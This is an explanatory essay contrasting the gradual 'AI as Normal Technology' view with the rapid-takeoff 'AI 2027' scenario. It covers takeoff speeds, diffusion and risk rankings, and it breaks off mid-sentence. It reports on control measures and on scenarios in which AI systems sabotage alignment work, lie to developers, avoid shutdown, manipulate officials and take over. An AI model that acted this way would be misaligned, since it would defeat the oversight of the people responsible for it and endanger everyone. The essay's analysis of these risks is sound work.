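# Slow AI Adoption or Rapid Takeoff: Which Risks Matter Most

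## What the disagreement is about

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, and the speed of change affects which dangers deserve the most attention. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people in charge throughout. Others expect AI systems to automate AI research soon, producing systems that within years advance faster than any institution can respond. The debate concerns five dangers: misuse of AI by people, surveillance, job disruption, the concentration of power among a few people, and takeover by AI systems.

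Two texts from April 2025 have come to represent these views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to very rapid gains. Members of both groups then wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and found that they agree about much of the next few years. They all think AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it came within a decade. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and working on its own, but faster and more cheaply.

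The two groups disagree about whether strong AGI is coming. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could produce strong AGI by scaling up language models. They think developing it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

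The disagreement is mostly about how the world works and less about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk and jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, evidence could settle much of the disagreement, at least for onlookers.

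### Two speeds and four futures

People often confuse how fast AI capability improves with how fast people put it to use. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion, or adoption, is the process by which people and organisations start using a technology, including the changes in work and rules that this requires.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human review, divides the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, a system exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Organisations then build it into products and workflows. Later, its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on labour before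 2045 can therefore both be right.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the speed of capability growth by how long AI takes to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. AI can "readily" automate a task if the switch would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority, even if they have not done so. The median in Davidson's simulations is about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The model ignores delays in deployment, so these are not forecasts of when offices or hospitals will change.

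Each speed can be high or low, which gives four futures:

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability growth | AI improves step by step, and industries take it up over decades. | AI gets only a little better each year, but within a few years most offices, schools and ministries depend on it. |
| Fast capability growth | Laboratories hold systems far beyond human ability while most workplaces look much as they did before. | AI automates its own research and remakes the economy and the state within a few years. |

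Fast progress inside laboratories with little visible outside is perhaps the least familiar of the four. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks could keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over many decades. In his extreme case, regulation stops AI from having almost any economic effect until AI systems suddenly disempower humanity, so someone who watched only the economy would have no warning. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both groups agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous because secrecy would hinder oversight.

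Adoption can also outpace capability. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although starting to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a workplace around AI.

*AI 2027* clearly describes fast capability growth and fast adoption. The normal technology view is harder to place because its forecast for capability depends on how capability is measured. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) by 2027 or 2028. But they think these tests are poor guides to real work, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They expect slow adoption whichever measure of capability is used.

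### How fast a "slow takeoff" is

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a takeoff is rapid if it takes months to a few years. Labels for takeoff speed have not been used consistently, which makes "slow takeoff" a confusing term. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved it for a process of decades or centuries, and called a takeoff of months or years moderate and one of minutes to days fast.

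The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave "slow" a very different meaning. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that the worse version will already transform the world. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

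Output that doubles in four years grows by roughly 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). At 3% a year, close to the present rate, doubling takes about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* also gave 3.1% for 2026. In the historical series that Davidson tabulates in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1977. Christiano's definition also includes an earlier step, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Even that earlier step needs growth of about 9% a year, three times today's rate.

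"Slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense and "slow diffusion" describe very different futures. In a slow takeoff, the economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, and then faster. Under slow diffusion, AI adds to growth through gradual yearly improvement. Treating the two phrases as synonyms makes Christiano and Narayanan seem to agree when they don't.

Growth figures can also give late warning. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year, world growth is still below 5% in the third year. In the seventh it is about 78%, although the AI part has grown at the same rate throughout.

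### Capability, power and physical power

Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on access, resources and permission as well as capability. Physical power is control over robots, factories, energy, weapons or other means of acting on matter.

An AI system that beats the best engineers and hackers on every test is very capable, but it would have very little power if it had no money, ran on a computer with no network connection, and gave its answers to a single researcher. If the researcher connected it to the internet and gave it a bank account, its power would grow at once. It still wouldn't control any machine that can lift, build or shoot, though it might pay or persuade people who control such machines.

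Davidson's growth model gives one estimate of how much the material side matters. In the model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed. Nobody has measured this limit in practice. A fourfold rise would still be enormous by ordinary standards, and AI might help produce the machines and technology that lift the limit.

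### The five dangers

Misuse is when people use AI to do harm that they could not do without it, or could not do as widely. For example, a criminal gang with no ambition to rule anyone might use an AI system to find weak points in a hospital's software, then lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

Surveillance here means using AI to watch, identify and profile people on a scale that human watchers could not manage. For example, a ministry could use AI to read every private message in the country and pick out people who are planning a protest. This may be legal in that country, and the systems may be working as the ministry intended, so a ban on criminal use of AI would not prevent it.

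Job disruption, the loss or worsening of work as AI takes over tasks, can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an insurer might hand its claims work to AI within a year, leaving the former staff with worse-paid jobs or none. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva told reporters that AI will over time affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, according to The Korea Times. Her figure covers jobs "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", so it includes work that AI improves and is not a forecast of unemployment.

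Power concentration means that a small group of people gains control that others can no longer check. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse an unlawful order, with AI systems that obey every order. Autonomous takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control against the will of the people they were supposed to serve. This would happen if the same AI systems stopped obeying the head of government, blocked every attempt to shut them down and kept running the army. The two scenarios share almost every step but differ in who holds control at the end.

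The other dangers also overlap with these. The ministry's surveillance would help a head of government find opponents, and workers replaced by AI can no longer strike. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, falls between job disruption and takeover, since people could lose control without anyone seizing it.

The two speeds affect these dangers differently. Job disruption depends on adoption, because a system can't replace workers until someone deploys it. Dangerous capabilities can matter well before they are widely used, so Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to capability, while labour policy can follow changes in the economy. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff also increases the risk of power concentration, because progress has less time to spread around the world.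 Fewer actors would then hold advanced AI, and one of them would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

### What it means for a danger to "dominate"

People who say that one danger dominates the others may mean that it is the most likely, the most severe, the least reversible or the most worth working on. A danger can easily rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Job disruption is a strong candidate for the most likely, since Georgieva says that some of it is already visible, but very few people would call it worse than a permanent takeover. An attack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month may kill many people and still leave a society that can rebuild, whereas a surveillance state might kill far fewer and last for generations.

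Likelihood and severity are also not enough to decide where to put effort. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments should plan for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it improbable, because the consequences would be so great. They also note that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether any given action would change that chance. A smaller danger that people can reduce may deserve more work than a larger one they cannot affect. So two people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about which danger is dominant.

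### The main texts, and AI by late 2026

Bostrom set out his three takeoff speeds in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Christiano's essay followed on 24 February 2018 and Davidson's report on 27 June 2023. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025 and *AI as Normal Technology* twelve days later. The joint essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop and appeared later that year. Sarma and colleagues published their review in 2026, and the current version of the study by Koçak and colleagues is dated 29 September 2026.

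By the end of 2025, AI systems could already carry out long technical tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take human professionals nearly five hours about half the time. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues report both. Developers have since released stronger models, so AI could do at least this much by late 2026. However, none of those who signed the joint essay in Asterisk would be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. By October 2026, IMF economists credited the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage to the world economy from higher oil and gas prices. World growth for the year still looked set to fall below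 that of 2025, but a war and a rise of almost 41% in oil prices also affected growth, so the figure is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

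## The case that institutions keep AI slow and under control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people can treat it as a tool and stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They describe their view as a median expectation, attach no probabilities to it, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

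Their economic forecast and their view of the risks both start from the claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when developers build it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up in their newsletter, describes a long causal chain from capability to impact. Each step takes time, and companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points along the way.

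### Four stages and their speed limits

The chain has four stages. Narayanan compared them with electrification in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul that July:

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Scientists discover the principles of electromagnetism. | Developers train better language models. |
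| Products | Inventors build electrical appliances. | Companies build coding agents on top of the models. |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace the steam engine and keep the old layout. | Programmers try the agents and learn which ways of using them work. |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the factory, and hiring, training and labour law change with it. | This has barely begun. Software might one day be tailored to each team. |

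New methods can come quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They still expect progress to slow somewhat because researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay relies on Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

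Turning a model into a product takes longer, because a product has to work nearly every time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained by playing against itself and within hours could beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let developers drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. This took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Office work has a milder version of the same problem, because much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten and AI has to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation.

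Narayanan's team has tried to measure the gap between capability and reliability in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, the chance of ten successes in a row is below 3% (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028), and someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished these cases, so it measured consistency, as well as how well agents handle small changes, whether they can detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that test scores overstate readiness for work, but it comes from the team whose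 theory it supports, and two years is too short to show that the gap will last for decades.

Early adopters then have to learn what a product is good for. People can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes can injure people, safety rules slow this stage further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

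Caution can be sensible here. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often needs many parties to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades.

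### Forty years from motor to assembly line

Before electricity, a factory had one steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine, left everything else in place and gained little. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from the economic historian Paul David, who found that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

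The gains came when owners used electricity to reorganize their factories. Wires could carry power to any spot on the floor, so machines no longer had to stand where a belt could reach them. Owners could arrange them in the order of the work, as an assembly line. This required new buildings, workers with more autonomy, different hiring and training, and new ways of controlling production. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so firms across many industries had to find it by experiment.

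The case shows that a better technology can be available for a generation without raising output much. It is less clear how well this applies to AI, since a law firm can install new software overnight, while a factory owner had to rebuild the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion, but they think only slightly, because habits change slowly and organisations even more slowly.

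### Superintelligence and self-improvement

People who expect a rapid takeoff often assume that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, would overcome these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They object to ranking species and machines on a single scale of intelligence, because nobody can measure intelligence that way and because AI's effects depend on power. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In their view, AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, and the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

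Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where speed of calculation matters so much that a person can add almost nothing to a good program. People running a nuclear reactor, for example, leave the fast part to a narrow automatic system and keep control of the whole. In other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and no intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained humans at predicting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

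This argument is weaker where speed matters. People with AI may make better decisions than AI alone, but they take longer. The essay itself warns that a company that has a person approve every step may lose out to a less careful rival. Speed could therefore decide which companies succeed, even where human judgement still improves decisions.

Their emphasis on the outside world also explains why recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, worries them less than it worries others. A better AI design does not shorten a clinical trial, which can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. In the keynote, Narayanan distinguished four achievements that people often conflate: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies another.

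"Self-improvement" could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He presented his doubts about machine creativity as hypotheses that need testing.

Clinical trials are an unusually strict bottleneck. Companies that write software or trade shares face nothing comparable, so external limits might hold back medicine for decades but barely slow some other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect sectors to change at different speeds.

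### Control without solved alignment

According to the guide, readers can accept the economic argument without accepting the safety argument. The two share little beyond the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

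Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then people lose control of the powerful systems. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they try to make sure it would use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want people to withhold power from AI systems.

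The essay lists many ways to do this, most of them borrowed from older kinds of engineering. For example, an AI system that pays a company's bills would have access to only one payments account, under the security principle of least privilege. A circuit breaker would halt it if payments passed a set limit, a delay would let staff reverse a mistaken transfer, and a simpler, more reliable program could check for odd requests. These measures would limit the damage whatever the system was trying to do.

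Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits to having a person approve every action, because that person soon starts approving actions without checking them. They expect this oversight to make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

They also think the market will reward good control, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a handful of companies, in an industry where people notice crashes and can usually trace the cause. They admit that social media developed differently, because it was hard to show which harms the platforms had caused and regulators were slow to act.

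Leaving out military AI creates a bigger gap in the argument. Armies command more physical power than any company, and a government at war may give AI systems authority that a cautious bank would refuse. The essay calls removing human bottlenecks an "ever-present temptation" even in civilian life. Narayanan said in the keynote that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, that would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He thinks people can prevent this, but only through policy and politics. The safety argument therefore depends on people continuing to refuse AI this kind of power even when granting it would be profitable.

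### How they rank the dangers

The April 2025 essay discusses accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harms. It makes developers and deployers mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short.

Competitors in an arms race cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, as companies did in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of poor safety. They see less reason to expect races between countries, because an unsafe AI system in a hospital mostly harms the country that installed it. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. They would counter misuse mainly with defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch AI-written scams.

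"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks it considers, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. The paper gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers estimated had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Observation is much less likely to settle an estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening within a decade.

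Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the well-known story of an AI system so intent on making paperclips that it seizes the world's resources. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument works well for clumsy systems, but less well for a system that behaves during tests and misbehaves later. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to help detect deception.

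*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes both that control without alignment is enough and that speculative risks deserve low priority. The asteroid seems to support the second objection, since ruling out an impact took further measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about systemic harms, which include mass surveillance, large job losses in particular occupations, inequality, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than catastrophic risks, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. The Industrial Revolution, for example, brought harsh working conditions and exploitation even though people controlled the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor consider systemic harms extremely serious, though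 unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power further, so they would rather make society more resilient.

### What has changed since April 2025

Narayanan at first made no exception for self-improvement. The technology publisher O'Reilly quoted him as saying that if it came, it would follow the same patterns as other advances. In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, he and Kapoor conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026 the caveat was part of his main claim, and he told the Seoul conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

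His forecast has changed much less. In the same keynote he said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that current models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people gradually remove the barriers around them.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will remove the faults of human institutions. They think the "Singularity", the moment when technology is supposed to transform everything, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is a further stage of it. They also think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They describe a language model as a statistical model of human writing that mechanically connects its users with the people who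 wrote its training texts.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI takeover looks less likely, although a system without its own motives could still do harm if people gave it a goal and the tools to pursue it. The history they draw on is not very reassuring about the other dangers, since industrialisation brought enormous shocks. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, on his blog Programmable Mutter, Farrell notes that they allow for sweeping social consequences but offer few specific arguments about what these might be.

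Some readers, such as the journalist Derek Thompson, have accepted only the economic half of the case. Thompson discussed the normal technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, citing average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields, such as hacking and biology, and thinks this justifies "extraordinary" measures. These conclusions are compatible because a dangerous capability can do harm before most firms adopt it.

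### Could AI do the adapting itself?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to study how a firm works, rewrite its procedures, prepare the paperwork for regulators and train the staff. The firm might not need to change at all. Companies routinely hire strangers without reorganising themselves, and they could do the same with an AI system that did everything a good remote employee does. If established firms held back, new ones built around AI could take their customers. This is the best objection to the forecast that adoption will take decades, and slow diffusion comes first on the AI Futures Project's list of claims to dispute.

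In the keynote, Narayanan pointed out that factory owners had also hoped for a drop-in replacement when they switched from steam to electricity. He also argued that today's agents are too unreliable to automate important work without supervision. Programmers adopted AI agents unusually early, yet writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work before that. The rest is deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to be accountable for it. If AI cut the time spent on coding to zero and left the rest unchanged, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much (1 / (1 − 1/3)).

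This argument is persuasive about present systems, but an AI system that could replace an employee could presumably also decide what to build. The remaining barriers would be those that even a brilliant new employee cannot get around, such as clinical trials, liability law and agreements among many organisations. These are strong in medicine and aviation, but much weaker for a start-up that sells software or a laboratory that automates its own research.

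Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the objection. They say their forecast holds however fast AI methods improve, but they agreed in the joint Asterisk essay that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology. Both statements can be true only if better methods alone cannot produce strong AGI. They believe this because they think strong AGI would need feedback from the real world. If laboratories found a substitute for that feedback, perhaps by training AI in realistic simulated workplaces, adaptation could take far less time than it did for electricity.

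## The case that rapid takeoff makes takeover by AI the main danger

In *AI 2027*, AI systems learn to do AI research with very little feedback from the outside world, since a computer can set a task, run the experiment and often score the result. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI systems, which kill almost everyone by 2030.

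Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people for their story, which they present as one possible future. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one can be.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

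The acceleration starts with programming. In early 2026, coding agents let OpenBrain make progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. Progress on algorithms is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns to extra programming.

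For a rapid takeoff to happen, AI systems must keep getting better at long programming tasks. METR found that the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. AI 2027 projects that if the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. Success on such tasks must also carry over to real research, and AI 2027 treats the task length needed for that as very uncertain.

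AI then has to take over the rest of research, including "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain teaches Agent-3 this by having thousands of copies work together on simulated research projects. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, running at about 50 times human speed. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and in December it reaches superintelligence.

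This step requires extra research to keep producing enough progress, even though each discovery makes the next one harder and the supply of chips grows no faster than before. In economists' terms, the returns to research effort (r) must stay above 1, the level above which automated research speeds up rather than slows down. The authors don't expect this to last. They note that a hundredfold speed-up would use up ten years' worth of human discoveries in about five weeks and then run into the same limits. The scenario therefore also needs those limits to be far above human ability. The authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth as long to five times as long.

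For most of this time OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. It cites safety when it withholds Agent-2 from the public, but it mainly wants to use the model for research. Only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-2.

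This secrecy is central to the argument that institutions would not slow a takeoff. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would not hold back this stage, because the only early adopter that matters is the technology company of about 3,000 people that built the AI. The argument also requires that the law let the company work unobserved, which seems realistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that current reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report.

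### Rivalry and delegation

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and China's leading company, DeepCent, stays about two months behind OpenBrain. In September, tests suggest that Agent-4 is working against its developers. Its alignment work improves when researchers add random noise to its computations, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. The safety team wants to stop using it. A whistleblower leaks the team's warning, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause, but a committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running.

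AI 2027 traces Agent-4's behaviour to its training, which mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects the training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore ends up with goals that earned high scores, such as continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. This step in the argument holds only if training produces lasting goals that conflict with what people want and the warning signs are ambiguous enough to dismiss. According to the paper, it could fail if the systems that automate research still reason in readable English, because developers would then notice misalignment much more easily.

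The committee members who vote to continue fear losing to China. Since a hostile superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it, they must also either doubt that Agent-4 is dangerous or believe that China will soon build something just as dangerous.

In *AI 2027*, the next model, Agent-5, gains power mainly because people give it power. It does superb work for OpenBrain, then for members of Congress, the cabinet and military leaders. *AI 2027* describes its persuasion as ordinary lobbying done extremely well, and does not assume that it can talk anyone into anything. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where they waive regulations so that AI can direct factory construction.

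The scenario requires leaders to abandon Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to withhold power from AI. They do so because each refusal seems to help the enemy and the AI has so far appeared trustworthy. The robot economy that follows also depends on how quickly factories can be built and converted. In the scenario, the American and Chinese zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

### The two endings

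In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems propose a peace treaty in 2029 that would replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the goals of the two AI systems. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. *AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, during rapid growth and public optimism. People therefore lose control about two and a half years before they see the harm.

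In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions isolated copies about their research and catches them lying when their answers contradict each other. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but speeds up AI research by a factor of only about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To stay ahead of China, the president makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. Developers solve alignment and people survive, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls superintelligence.

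The authors recommend neither course. In their introduction to an interview about the team's later work, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Solving alignment would prevent the takeover, but it could make power concentration worse, because whoever commanded the AI systems could rely on them to obey.

### How the forecast dates have moved

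AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving in 2027, the single year its authors thought most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. In the scenario, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, whereas Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. In July 2025 the authors revised their forecasting model, which made its median a year and a half later.

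In 2026 their dates moved closer again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its next update, the latest available, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly further.

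Even the mid-2028 date is more than a year later than in the scenario. A later start would give governments and safety researchers more time to prepare, but it would not by itself slow takeoff once AI had automated research. The changing dates are therefore weak evidence about whether takeover is the main danger.

### Why takeover might outrank the other dangers

People can recover from many disasters because some institutions keep working. After a cyberattack or a wave of job losses, governments, courts and voters can repair at least part of the damage. AI systems that had taken over would control or destroy those institutions and would have reason to block any attempt to restore them, so a takeover would be permanent. People have no reliable way to prevent one, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its developers has the goals they intended.

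An AI takeover and a dictatorship backed by a loyal AI army could both be permanent. The dictator could disable every institution that might remove him and order the AI to enforce his wishes after his death. But an AI takeover could happen even if every leader and developer meant well, because it doesn't require a person who wants power.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most extreme version of the argument, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers train AI systems without designing their goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems' goals to differ from what developers intended in similarly strange ways.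 A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the resources they need to live. They also argue that developers could not learn from a serious failure, because the first one would kill everyone.

They therefore see no point in waiting for clearer evidence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, advises against merely preserving the option to stop AI research later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

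The risk depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes able to take over. If capability rises gradually, developers may see serious failures in systems that are almost strong enough to do so, and learn from them. If it rises within weeks, as in *AI 2027*, they may not have time. The comparison with natural selection is also imperfect, because developers can examine their results and try again, which natural selection could not, though a deceptive system might pass their tests.

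Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They make a more cautious case about an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would take months or less. They argue that it could increase the risks in three ways:

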